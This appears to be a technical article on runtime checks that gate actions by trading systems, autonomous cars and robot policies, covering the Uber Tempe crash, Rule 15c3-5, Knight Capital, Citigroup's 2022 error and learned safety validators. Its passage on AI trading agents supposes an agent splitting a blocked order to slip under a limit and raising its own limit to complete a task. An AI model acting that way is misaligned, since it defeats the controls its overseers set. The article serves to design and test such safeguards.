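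SENTIL flagged 23 violations on the drive, three of them when the predicted collision risk rose too high in dense merging traffic. Nobody independently checked which of the 23 were real hazards or how many hazards the tool missed, so the test gives neither a false-alarm rate nor a miss rate. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the overhead of connecting SENTIL to other software, below 0.5% in the text but 1.9% to 4.8% in the table. The timings would be more convincing if another team reproduced them.

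### False alarms per hour

A false-alarm rate that looks tiny per check can still make a machine unusable. A system that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If it wrongly rejects 0.01% of safe actions and each rejection stops the machine, it causes 3.6 false stops an hour. Limiting false stops to one per 1,000 hours requires a false-alarm rate of one in 36 million. SENTIL's 23 flags were only 0.004% of its cycles, but if every flag had been false and had stopped the car, the car would have stopped about every five minutes.

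A very low false-alarm rate also takes a long time to confirm. By the 3/N rule, showing that false alarms occur no more than once in 36 million checks requires about 108 million checks in safe conditions with no false alarms. At ten checks a second, that takes 3,000 hours of operation.

Late verdicts should be included in the count of misses and false alarms. If the fallback stops the machine whenever a verdict is late, a check whose 99th-percentile delay equals its deadline causes 360 false stops an hour. If the system carries on without the verdict, a late warning about an unsafe action counts as a miss.

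False alarms can also far outnumber justified ones. Suppose hazards arise once every 100 hours and the check catches 90% of them. With 3.6 false stops an hour, the operator sees 400 false stops for every justified one, and will probably start to ignore the check or switch it off.

The figures so far are for independent checks, but camera images a tenth of a second apart are almost identical. A reflection that resembles a person might cause 20 false alarms in two seconds. If every false alarm came in such a burst, 3.6 an hour would mean one stop about every five and a half hours. Repeated checks are also less likely to catch a real hazard than independent ones would be, because whatever hides it in one image usually hides it in the next.

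A designer who requires several alarms in a row before stopping is relying on successive errors being independent. Suppose a check runs 10 times a second and wrongly rejects 1% of safe actions, and the system stops only after three rejections in a row. If the errors were independent, the system would make a false stop about once every 28 hours. If the overall rate is still 1% but each false alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another, it makes about 29 false stops an hour. Stopping at the first alarm would have caused 36, so the rule removes only a fifth of the false stops, and it delays every justified stop by at least 0.2 s.

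*How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) raises an alarm when a running score passes a threshold, so the suspicious steps don't have to be consecutive. With the paper's settings, the score rises by 0.95 at each suspicious step and falls by 0.05 at each normal one, but never below zero. A lasting false signal such as the reflection raises this score just as a real fault does. For any such rule, the designer should count separate false stops over many hours of safe operation, because an estimate made by multiplying the error rate per image can be badly wrong.

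### The Uber crash in Tempe

Uber's experimental self-driving cars waited before braking to guard against false alarms. On 18 March 2018, one of them struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in its report HAR-19/03.

| Time before impact | Speed | What the system did |
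|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 71 km/h | Radar detected her; the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 s | 72 km/h | Lidar (laser ranging) detected an unknown object, which the software treated as stationary |
| 4.2 to 2.7 s | 72 km/h | The classification alternated between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 s | 72 km/h | The software reclassified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
| 1.5 s | 70 km/h | It placed her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
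| 1.2 s | 70 km/h | It placed her fully in the car's path; steering around her was no longer possible, and the one-second wait began |
| 0.2 s | 65 km/h | The wait ended; the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 s | 63 km/h | The human operator took the steering wheel |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time its classification of her changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

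Uber called the one-second wait "action suppression". It began when avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. For that second, or until the operator took over, the system held back braking while it verified the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators that it had added the wait because false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when the wait began, and she was looking down until about one second before impact.

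The wait used 1.0 of the 1.2 seconds that remained. After it, the software would brake at maximum force only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to soften the impact. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 m away when the wait began. Braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would not have prevented the collision, but it would have reduced the impact speed from 63 to about 28 km/h. The actual speed would have been higher because brakes take time to build up force. With Uber's limit on how quickly braking could increase, the impact speed would have been roughly 50 to 55 km/h. Removing only the wait would therefore have helped much less than removing both the wait and that limit.

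Most of the time was lost before the wait began. The car was about 74 m from the point of impact 3.9 seconds before the crash and could have stopped by braking at a moderate 2.7 m/s². Fortune (2019) reports Uber's own assessment, given to the NTSB, that the software it revised after the crash would have started controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

The system might have had time for a one-second confirmation with four seconds left, but not with 1.2. A designer who adds a confirmation step has to subtract its full length from the time remaining after the latest moment at which the system might recognise a hazard. The system can also alert the operator and begin gentle braking while it confirms, so that a false alarm causes a brief slowdown instead of an emergency stop.

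### Fast checks that measure the wrong thing

Gupta compared several low-compute checks on the movements that three robot policies, the models that choose a robot's actions, produced in simulation. His tool took about 13 microseconds per call, so delay was not a concern. He tested how well each check's score distinguished runs in which the robot failed its task from successful ones.

His measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. A value of 1 means every failed run scored higher than every successful one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

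| What the check measured | VQ-BeT | ACT | Diffusion Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often movements reversed direction | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| Jerk (how abruptly acceleration changed) | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Speed-limit violations | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.41 |

VQ-BeT builds its movements from a fixed set of learned pieces, while ACT and Diffusion Policy produce continuous movements. Counting speed violations was almost useless for predicting failure in the latter two. ACT typically failed by making smooth, physically normal movements that didn't accomplish the task. Diffusion Policy's successful runs had slightly more violations than its failed ones, which Gupta attributes to larger and more confident movements. Frequent reversals, which indicated that a robot was oscillating instead of making progress, helped predict failure for all three policies.

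Speed limits are still useful despite these results, because they reduce how hard an arm can hit someone, whether or not the arm is succeeding at its task. But an arm that stays below the limit isn't necessarily safe or working properly.

The reversal scores also need caution because Gupta calculated them over whole runs. A robot that has already failed may waver until time runs out, so part of the score could reflect behavior after the failure, whereas a runtime check must give its warning while there is still time to act. The AUROC values come from simulation, with 100 runs each for VQ-BeT and Diffusion Policy and 50 for ACT. AUROC also averages over all possible alarm thresholds, so even 0.93 doesn't show that a check can catch failures at 3 false alarms in 100 million. Setting a threshold for an activation probe presents the same difficulty.

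Gupta's tool also corrected commands that broke its limits. Task success fell from 58% to 57% for Diffusion Policy, from 56.5% to 54.5% for VQ-BeT, and from 62% to 56% for ACT. None of these drops was statistically significant, but with 50 runs per condition, the ACT test could easily miss a real loss of six percentage points.

### A test list

A check's delay, misses and false alarms affect one another, so a designer needs to test them together on the complete system.

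1. Load test. Run the check for hours at its deployed rate on the deployed hardware, in the busiest scenes and with all other software running. Record the mean, 99th percentile and slowest delay of both the check and the model it checks.
2. Injected delay. Hold back verdicts by increasing amounts, at random as well as steadily, and drop some altogether. Record the delay at which accidents or task failures begin to rise, as Weng and Yun did for late driving commands.
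3. Injected faults. Insert unsafe commands, frozen camera images and missing objects at random moments. Count a fault as caught only if the system reaches a safe state in time. Even if the check catches all of 300 independent faults, its true miss rate for faults of that kind could still be about 1%.
4. Safe operation. Run the system for many hours without faults and count separate false stops, including those that late verdicts cause.
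5. Closed-loop trials. Let the check intervene, and compare the same tasks with and without it. Recorded data can't show what happens after an intervention, because a robot that stops or changes course meets a different situation from the one in the recording.

For the closed-loop trials, Liu and colleagues recommend starting in a simulator, then testing whether the results hold under realistic sensor conditions, and only then using a real robot. For dangerous tests on real robots, they advise safety cages, low speed and force, soft targets and an independent emergency stop.

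They also want researchers to report the reduction in successful attacks alongside task success, false stops, delay, interventions, recoveries and computing overhead. For accidental failures, researchers would report the reduction in accidents instead. All the figures should come from the same runs with the same alarm threshold. Otherwise a developer could combine the catch rate from a strict setting with the task success from a lenient one, even though no check that could be deployed would achieve both.

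## Putting fixed limits on every order in automated trading

Of the four settings, the fastest trading leaves the least time for a check, about 1 µs in the budget worked out earlier. Regulators also require a blocking check in this setting. Since 2011, brokers in the United States have had to test orders against fixed limits before the orders reach an exchange, and the European Union has similar rules. The checks are fast enough because each one only compares a number in the order with a stored number.

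### From signal to exchange

A trading program reads a market signal, such as a price change, and decides what to buy or sell, how much, and at what price. If the order is large, an algorithm divides this "parent" order into smaller "child" orders and spreads them over time. A router program then sends each child order to an exchange, which matches it with an order in the opposite direction. This match is the commit point, after which the firm can no longer cancel the order on its own, though exchanges sometimes cancel executed trades.

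According to the SEC (2010), the US securities regulator, only registered brokers can be members of a US stock exchange. A hedge fund therefore trades under a broker's identifier, and the broker is legally responsible for every order the fund sends.

The limits should apply after the last program that can create or change an order. Otherwise, a faulty router can turn one approved order into thousands of unchecked orders.

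### Six limits and one order

Suppose a client's program wants to buy 2,000 shares at $20.10 while the market price is $20.00. The table shows how the usual limits would apply to this order. The limit settings are invented.

| Limit | What the check compares | Setting | This order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price band | The order's price with the market price plus a margin | $21.00 (5% above market) | $20.10: passes |
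| Order size | The number of shares with a maximum | 10,000 shares | 2,000: passes |
| Order value | Price times shares with a maximum | $100,000 | $40,200: passes |
| Credit | The client's total so far, plus this order, with a maximum | $1,000,000 | $930,000 + $40,200 = $970,200: passes |
| Message rate | Messages sent this second with a maximum | 100 | 41st: passes |
| Duplicates | Identical orders in the last second with a maximum | 3 | 1st: passes |

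The whole check takes one multiplication, one addition and six comparisons, and then updates the running totals. If the program malfunctions and immediately repeats the order, the second order passes five of the limits, but it would raise the client's total to $1,010,400, so the credit limit blocks it.

A firm needs several limits because each misses errors that another catches. The SEC gives the example of a person who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but types 2 shares at $2,000. Both orders are worth $4,000, so the value and credit limits treat them the same. The mistaken order is also well within the size limit, so only the price band catches it.

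The credit limit has to count orders when they enter the market. If it counted only executed trades, a client with a $1 million limit could have 100 open orders of $50,000 each, and a sudden price move could execute all $5 million before the check reacted. Some strategies cancel most of their orders, however, and counting every order in full would block some needlessly. The SEC lets a broker discount open orders by their likelihood of executing, if it keeps testing the accuracy of its estimates. With a 90% discount, each open order counts for a tenth of its value, so the same 100 orders would use $500,000 of credit, though the client could still owe $5 million if they all executed.

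When a client trades on several exchanges, checking each order against a shared running total would cause delays, because updates would have to travel between the exchanges. The SEC instead allows the broker to divide the client's credit limit among the exchanges in advance. With a $1 million limit and five exchanges, each gets $200,000, and the check at each exchange can run without waiting for data from the others. But the broker can't move unused credit between exchanges during trading, so the check at one exchange may reject an order from a client who has used only a fifth of the total limit.

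Duplicate orders are harder to define, since some sound strategies send the same order repeatedly. Commenters on the SEC's draft rule pointed this out, and the SEC replied that brokers should consider each client's usual trading pattern when setting this limit.

A wrongly rejected order can also cause a loss. The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) on Citigroup's London arm describes a case from May 2018. To move a client's holding from another bank, Citigroup had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price. The exchange rejected both orders because each exceeded its limit of €20 million. Staff noticed only the rejected purchase, split it in two, and got the first part, for 2 million shares, into the closing auction. With no matching sale, the purchase pushed up the price, which fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million. A check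 that linked the two orders could have accepted or rejected them as a pair.

### What the US rule requires

Before the rule, some brokers let clients send orders straight to an exchange without any checks, which traders called "naked" access. The SEC cites an estimate that such orders made up 38% of daily US share volume. It describes a hypothetical faulty algorithm that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If nobody noticed for two minutes, the algorithm would place 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The SEC also cites a real case from 30 September 2008, when erroneous orders from a single firm helped push Google's share price down by 93% at one point.

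Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC adopted in November 2010, ended naked access. Before an order enters the market, the broker's systems must automatically block it if

- it would take the client, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital limit;
- its price or size is out of range, or it looks like a duplicate;
- the client or the broker may not trade that security;
- it breaks a rule that a firm can only obey before entry, such as a trading halt.

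The broker must also restrict its trading systems to authorised people and immediately report executed trades to its surveillance staff. It can look for fraud and manipulation later.

The limits must be under the broker's direct and exclusive control. A client that ran its own limits would, in the SEC's view, be policing itself. The broker may buy the technology from an independent company or an exchange, but it must investigate whether the product works. Only the broker may decide to change the settings, though clients may add stricter limits of their own. A broker may assign some legal checks, but not the financial ones, to another registered broker that knows the client better. The original broker remains responsible for those checks. Each year the broker's chief executive must certify that the controls comply with the rule.

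### The objections about speed

Several commenters objected that the checks would slow orders and reduce liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price. One warned that delays from an independent risk system "could destroy the business model" of some brokers and options traders. Another feared that slower client orders would give the broker's own traders an advantage. A third proposed counting only executed trades, so the broker would block further orders only after a client had exceeded the limit.

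The SEC conceded much of this. It expected the rule to add latency, reduce liquidity and raise trading costs, and it thought some smaller firms might have to do less algorithmic trading. It judged that ending unchecked access was worth these drawbacks. To limit them, it asked for only one layer of checks per order. It also applied the rule to brokers' own trading, which removed part of the advantage the commenter feared.

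The SEC also observed that some brokers had refused to offer naked access because of the risk, and that without a rule, competition could force them to offer it anyway. The rule applied Christiano's coordination remedy by binding every broker.

The financial cost remained in dispute. The SEC estimated that the 1,375 affected brokers would together spend about $114 million initially and then $113 million a year, or roughly $82,000 a year each. Commenters estimated that the technology alone would cost one firm from $500,000 to more than $2 million a year. The SEC replied that its figure was an average and that most brokers already had nearly everything the rule required.

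### Making the check faster

The rule requires every broker to run the check, but some can run it faster than others. An ordinary processor does the arithmetic in nanoseconds (billionths of a second). Moving the order from the network into a program and back takes much longer, and the delay varies with whatever else the computer is doing.

The fastest firms therefore check orders against the limits on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits an engineer can configure for a single task. Vendors report delays well under a microsecond for these checks, but independent measurements are scarce. A vendor can also make its product look faster by timing only the comparisons, not receiving the order or sending it on.

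The claim seems plausible from a rough calculation. Suppose the chip takes a step every 4 nanoseconds (ns). It can test all six limits at once because none depends on the result of another, so ten steps in a row, or 40 ns, might be enough. A 150-byte order message takes 120 ns to arrive over a 10-gigabit connection and another 120 ns to leave. The total of 280 ns, most of it spent moving the message, would fit within the 1 µs budget.

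A dedicated circuit also performs the same steps for every order and doesn't share its processor with other programs. Its longest delay should therefore be close to its average, except when a burst of orders has to queue. A buyer should time the chip during such bursts, with every limit switched on.

### The European rules

While the US rule leaves much of the design to the broker, the European Union names the types of limits. *Resilience of Trading Systems*, a chapter of the EU's regulation on algorithmic trading, lists price collars, maximum order values, maximum order volumes and message limits. The collars must work both for single orders and over a period of time, and must differ between financial instruments.

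The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016) uses different controls for different risks. Pre-trade limits apply before an order reaches the exchange. Real-time alerts warn staff when trading looks disorderly or has breached a limit. Post-trade controls track the risk the firm has already taken on.

A firm must also have a kill function. The European Commission defines this as the ability, in an emergency, to immediately cancel any or all of the firm's unexecuted orders on any or all of the exchanges it uses. A kill function can't undo executed trades, and if a person has to trigger it, these trades keep accumulating while that person works out what is wrong.

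Nearly ten years after the regulation, national regulators still differed in how they supervised even these simple limits. On 26 February 2026 ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets supervisor, published a briefing for them on areas where their practice had diverged, including pre-trade controls, testing, governance and the outsourcing of trading systems. The law firm CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* explains that the briefing draws on a joint review of pre-trade controls from 2022. The briefing is not binding, and firms don't have to explain why they depart from it.

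### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading. On 1 August 2012, a year after Rule 15c3-5 took effect, a fault in its router cost it more than $460 million. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), traces the fault to old code. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Knight stopped using a router function called Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending more child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In July 2012 Knight installed new code that reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on, but a technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers.

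When the market opened, that server began sending child orders and received no signal to stop. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owed $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own.

Knight did have limits, but it applied most of them before orders reached the router, when the 212 orders still looked normal. One price limit carried over to child orders, but it didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, as these had. The individual trades also averaged only about 100 shares, so a limit on the size of a single order would probably have allowed nearly all of them.

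Two simple checks placed after the router could have stopped the error. The first checks whether the child orders add up to more than their parent order. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were complete, but it didn't pass this information to the router. The second checks whether the firm's total position exceeds a maximum. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block an order.

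Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, and at that rate they would have passed $2 million within a second. A limit that blocked orders might have had to be higher, because the account also held positions from other sources. Even a $100 million limit would have stopped the router after about 40 seconds. If losses had grown in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost about $7 million by then.

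Knight relied on people instead. Its main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades, raised no automatic alerts, didn't display the limits, and fell behind when volume was high. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned a Power Peg error, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, the router made about 1,500 trades a second while staff tried to fix the fault. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which started Power Peg on those as well.

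In October 2013 the SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million in the first enforcement action under the rule. Knight's own review had concluded that the firm complied. Staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, but had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Anyone judging a set of limits should check, for each program in the system, which limit would stop bad orders from that program.

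### Citigroup, 2022

Citigroup's London arm had far more limits than Knight when one of its traders made a typing error on 2 May 2022. The trader meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million but entered 58 million in the field for the number of units, each worth over $7,600. This created a basket of 349 orders worth $444 billion. *Final Notice* (2024), from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, describes what each limit did. Citigroup's staff called a limit "hard" if the trader couldn't override it and "soft" if the trader could.

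| Limit | Setting | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Value of one order | Hard, $2 billion | With the limit on shares, stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion |
| Shares in one order | Hard, 200 million | See above |
| Value of one order | Soft, $50 million | Trader overrode it |
| One order as a share of the stock's average daily volume | Soft, 30% | Trader overrode it |
| Value of the whole basket | Soft, $100 million | Trader overrode it |
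| Value of the whole basket | Hard, missing in London | Would have stopped every order |
| One order as a share of average daily volume | Hard, missing on this route | Would have stopped every order |
| Price change since the order arrived | Suspends the order at 15% | Suspended 8 orders worth $2.4 billion |

The soft limits failed because of how the software presented them. The trader received 711 warnings in one window, which showed 18 lines at a time, and could override all the soft ones with one click, without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 of the 711 were hard blocks. The warning about the basket's total value didn't give the value, because market data was missing. The same missing data had already misled the trader on the order screen. The software replaced the missing index price with −1, multiplied it by 58 million units, and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the sale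 the trader had intended. A check that lacks the data it needs should block the order or display an error rather than show a plausible number.

The hard limit of $2 billion per order was about 12,000 times the average order in the intended basket. The orders in the mistaken basket averaged $1.3 billion, so most of them passed. Citigroup had introduced a hard limit on whole baskets at its New York desk in 2013 but had never introduced one in London. In March 2020, staff raised the limit on price changes from 5% to 15% because the pandemic had made markets volatile, and nobody reviewed it afterwards.

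The algorithm received orders worth $189 billion and was designed to spread them over the day. Several of its own controls suspended 242 of the 284 orders. The trader noticed the mistake and cancelled about 14 minutes after the first warning. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, less than 1% of the total. Spreading out the orders had given a person time to step in, which Knight's router never did. An index of European shares outside the UK still fell by just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

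The monitoring teams did not respond in time. The team that usually watched these orders was on leave, and its replacement did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. The PRA found that another team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team reported the problem by email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. The PRA also criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately and never following an order through all of them.

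Citigroup lost $48 million on the trades. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA £33.9 million, each after a 30% discount for settling. Within two weeks the bank had cut the hard limit on a single order to $250 million, restored the 5% limit on price changes, and added both missing hard limits in London. The new limit on a basket is $4 billion, as in New York. A basket 60 times the size the trader intended would still be under that limit, although the other limits might stop some of its orders.

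### What fixed limits can't judge

A fixed limit caps the size of a mistake, but it doesn't test whether the order makes sense. A strategy that loses a little on every trade can run all day without exceeding its limits. A firm can set a separate limit on losses, as Knight did for some strategies, but that limit takes effect only after the money has been lost.

Manipulative orders can also pass every limit. A trader might place large buy orders to suggest strong demand, sell as the price rises, and then cancel the buy orders. Each order's price and size can be within the limits. The scheme is illegal because of the trader's intent, which is visible, if at all, only in the pattern of orders and cancellations. Finding that pattern takes more data and time than a blocking check has, which helps explain why Rule 15c3-5 leaves such surveillance until after the trade.

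Each broker's limits also cover only its own orders. If 200 firms each sell $20 million of shares on the same signal, they sell $4 billion together, even though each firm stays within its limits. On 6 May 2010, US markets fell by more than 5% within minutes and soon recovered, which the SEC cites as an example of how quickly prices can move across many securities. Tighter limits at each firm could shrink such a fall, but they would also block ordinary large trades. Some other measures, such as a pause in trading, have to come from the exchanges.

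### AI agents that place orders

ESMA says it included a section on AI in its briefing because firms now make extended use of AI in algorithmic trading. The section is meant to help supervisors assess new risks and make sure that firms use AI responsibly. JD Supra's legal summary, *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU*, adds that the section covers how the trading rules interact with the EU's AI Act.

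The same summary reports that ESMA counts trading as algorithmic if a computer algorithm sets any parameter of an order, even when people also intervene. The sole exceptions are algorithms that only route orders or process completed trades. By that test, an AI agent that chooses an order's price or size falls under the EU's pre-trade controls, even if a person approves each order.

As of late 2026, there is little public evidence on how many orders AI agents place or how often limits block them. The limits should work the same way for an agent as for any other program, because they check only the order, not how the agent decided to place it. But an agent may respond differently to a rejection. If a $100,000 limit blocks its $500,000 order, it may submit five $100,000 orders, each of which passes. Splitting orders is normal practice, so the firm can't simply forbid it and has to rely on the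 credit limit, which counts the total.

The SEC's insistence on exclusive control matters especially for an agent that can write code or edit files. Knight's and Citigroup's software could not change its own limits, but an agent with access to the settings might raise one to complete its task. The firm should keep the limits on a separate system that the agent can't modify, such as the chip that passes orders to the exchange.

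## Checking a planned movement before a robot or car carries it out

A trading system can check an order against a limit using only the numbers in the order. A movement is harder to check because its safety also depends on the surroundings. A speed of 0.8 m/s is harmless in the middle of a room but too fast 20 cm from a wall. The check therefore has to predict where a command will take the robot or car. Control engineers have long done this with formulas that a small processor can evaluate in microseconds, but those formulas need the hazard expressed as a number, such as a distance. For hazards that are hard to express that way, researchers now train neural networks as validators, which take tens or hundreds of milliseconds to run.

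### Switching to a simpler controller

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a design called Simplex in the 1990s. A controller that is capable but not proved safe runs the machine, with a simple controller that engineers have proved safe as a backup. In every control cycle, a switch checks whether the next command could take the machine into a state from which the simple controller couldn't recover. If so, the switch gives control to the simple controller.

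Suppose a mobile robot approaches a wall at 1 m/s, can speed up or brake at 2 m/s², and gets a new command every 20 ms. The simple controller brakes. The robot needs 25 cm to stop from 1 m/s, but the switch has to act earlier because the capable controller might accelerate for one more cycle. In that cycle, the robot would cover 2 cm and reach 1.04 m/s, and it would then need another 27 cm to stop. The switch therefore has to hand control to the simple controller about 29 cm from the wall.

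If the switch needed an extra 100 ms to decide, the robot could accelerate for 120 ms, and the handover would have to happen at 52 cm. Allowing for this delay would keep the robot safe, but the capable controller could no longer drive at full speed within half a metre of anything.

Most machines have to track more than one distance and one speed. Let x be the list of a machine's positions and speeds. If the motion is roughly linear, engineers can calculate a matrix P in advance such that xᵀPx never grows while the simple controller is running. If every state with xᵀPx ≤ 1 is also within the machine's limits, the switch only has to compute xᵀPx and hand control to the simple controller before it exceeds 1.

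The proof covers only the simple controller and the switch, so the capable controller can be a neural network with billions of parameters. The proof holds only if the sensors measure the machine's state correctly. The machine also needs a simple behaviour that is safe in every state where the switch might activate it, which is easier to find for a robot arm than for a car on a motorway.

### Reducing a command to the nearest safe one

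A Simplex switch replaces the whole command, even when a slightly slower one would have been safe. A control barrier function allows a smaller correction. The designer chooses a function h of the machine's state that is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the edge of danger. A filter then permits only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −α·h

The closer the machine is to the edge, the more slowly it may approach. The constant α sets how late it can start slowing down.

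Suppose the same robot must stay at least 10 cm from the wall and takes a speed command u. If x is the distance to the wall, then h = x − 0.1 (in metres), and h shrinks at the speed u. The condition becomes

u ≤ α·(x − 0.1)

Let α be 2 per second, and suppose the planner keeps commanding 0.8 m/s. At 60 cm from the wall the limit is 1.0 m/s, so the command passes unchanged. At 35 cm the limit is 0.5 m/s, so the filter sends 0.5 m/s, the permitted speed closest to the planner's command. At 15 cm it sends 0.1 m/s. Commands to back away always pass. If the robot follows the limit exactly, the remaining gap halves about every 0.35 seconds and never reaches zero.

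The strength of the robot's brakes determines how large α can be. A robot that follows the limit has to brake at α times its speed. With α = 2, that is 2 m/s² at 1 m/s, which this robot can just manage. Raising α to 5 would let the robot drive faster near the wall, but it would need brakes two and a half times as strong.

The filter also has to run often enough. The robot moves 1 cm if it holds the 0.5 m/s command for 20 ms, but if a slow check makes it hold the command for 600 ms, it moves 30 cm and ends up 5 cm from the wall, inside the clearance. In this example, the robot stays safe only if a new command arrives at least every 1/α seconds, or 500 ms.

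With several joints and obstacles, each obstacle adds a condition of this kind, and the filter looks for the command closest to the planner's that satisfies them all. For small systems, a computer can solve this within one control cycle. Sometimes no command satisfies every condition, for instance when moving away from one object means moving towards another. The filter also doesn't plan a way around obstacles, so if the planner keeps commanding a robot to drive through a wall, the robot will stand in front of it indefinitely.

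Some controllers issue commands such as "accelerate" or "brake" instead of a number that a filter can reduce. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (Sarwar, Pinisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that can delay, drop or add such commands. In its example, a car with cruise control must stay more than 10 m behind another car driving at a steady 50 km/h. The following car starts 95 m behind at 10 m/s, and its faulty controller accelerates so much that the car would get too close.

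The filter allows acceleration only when the gap exceeds 100 m. It delays the first "accelerate" command from 1.0 to 1.29 seconds, when the gap reaches 100 m, and drops a later one because the gap is only 79 m. At 10.67 seconds, between two of the controller's one-second ticks, it adds a "decelerate" command. A filter that could act only when the controller did might be up to a second late.

The example also shows that a written rule can be crude. The first delay did not prevent any danger, since the car was slower than the one ahead and the gap was widening. The rule also assumes that the car ahead keeps a constant speed, whereas the safe-distance formula for following cars allows for hard braking.

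### Learning which commands are already too late

In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) point out that classical filters assume a fixed, formally specified set of states to avoid. But a home robot might have to avoid the wine bottle one day and the milk carton the next. Their filter takes the constraint as a sentence, such as "avoid the milk box", along with two camera images and the arm's position.

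It builds on Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method for working out which states are already lost. A robot moving at 1 m/s, 20 cm from a wall, hasn't hit anything, but it needs 25 cm to stop. The method gives each state the value

V(s) = the largest, over all ways of acting, of the smallest future margin h

For this robot, h is the distance to the wall. Even full braking, the best available action, would leave the robot 5 cm too far forward, so V is −0.05. A negative V means no action can prevent the failure. Computing V exactly is practical only for simple systems with known physics, so Tabbara and colleagues train a neural network, the critic, to estimate the value of each proposed command. A second network, the safety actor, is trained to output the safest command available.

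When the critic's score for a command falls below a small margin, the filter replaces the command in one of two ways. The direct method carries out the safety actor's command instead. The more careful method samples up to 200 candidates, some from the safety actor and some by slightly varying the original command, and picks the one closest to the original that the critic accepts. This imitates how the barrier filter chooses the nearest safe command.

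| Result in simulation | No filter | Careful sampling | Direct method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay per command | none | about 220 ms | about 43 ms |
| Three blocks: full stack built in the required order | 0% | 52% | 33% |
| Three blocks: every grasped block was the correct one | 0% | 80% | 86% |
| Moving a block: task completed | 100% | 40% | 46% |
| Moving a block: hit a forbidden object | 76% | 46% | 44% |
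| Wiping a table: dirt removed | 62% | 6% | 5% |
| Wiping a table: hit a forbidden object | 84% | 72% | 66% |

The robot needs a command every 50 ms, so only the direct method is fast enough. The careful method could reach 52% because the simulator waited for the filter. On the block task, its advantage was that it finished the job more often. The direct method obeyed the constraint slightly more often, but its larger corrections could leave the gripper where it couldn't grasp the block. On the other two tasks, the direct method hit forbidden objects slightly less often, though with about 50 runs per task, differences of a few points could be due to chance.

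Neither method comes close to guaranteeing safety. On the wiping task, the arm still hit a forbidden object in about two thirds of runs and removed almost no dirt, often because it jittered in front of the obstacle. The timing is also optimistic, because Tabbara and colleagues ran the tests on a data-centre chip and the robot's own controller was a short script that took less than half a millisecond. A vision-language-action model would take many times longer than the 7 ms left in the budget.

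The vision and language part of π0.5 takes up almost all of the filter's 43 ms, turning the images and the sentence into numbers. The critic and the actor together take less than 1 ms, so checking more candidates takes much less time than processing the scene again, and a designer could try 10 or 20 candidates instead of 200.

The same paper tests whether general vision-language models could define the failures instead. The test used eleven models, with 250 images in which a robot was violating a constraint and 250 in which it wasn't. The best model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, detected 56% of the violations, and GPT-5.5 detected 53%. Two models classified every image as safe. Being large doesn't guarantee that a slow reviewer, such as the 500 ms language model on the robot arm, is accurate.

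### Validators for action chunks

*Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds a validator to RynnVLA-002, a robot model that generates short sequences of actions, called chunks. The validator checks five commands at a time. It takes as input the instruction, the camera image, the arm's position and the proposed chunk. It outputs a probability that the chunk is valid and a separate estimate of how much the chunk helps or hurts.

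If the probability is below 0.275, the validator rejects the chunk and the robot model generates another with new random noise. After five rejections, the robot carries out the rejected chunk with the highest probability instead of waiting for a valid one, even if all five are bad. The validator also doesn't check the first 20 steps of any task.

Sun and colleagues labelled the training chunks automatically. They took 1.28 million chunks from reinforcement learning runs, in which a critic network had learned to estimate future reward. They lowered the scores of chunks that came shortly before a collision or a dropped object, then labelled any chunk that scored below a threshold as invalid, which was about 5% of them.

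In simulation, the average success rate across four groups of tasks rose from 30.79% to 37.62%, with 10,000 runs per group. Picking randomly among several generated chunks did not consistently improve results, so the gain came from the validator's choice rather than the extra attempts. On six tasks that the robot model already did well, the success rate rose from 86.5% to 90.7%.

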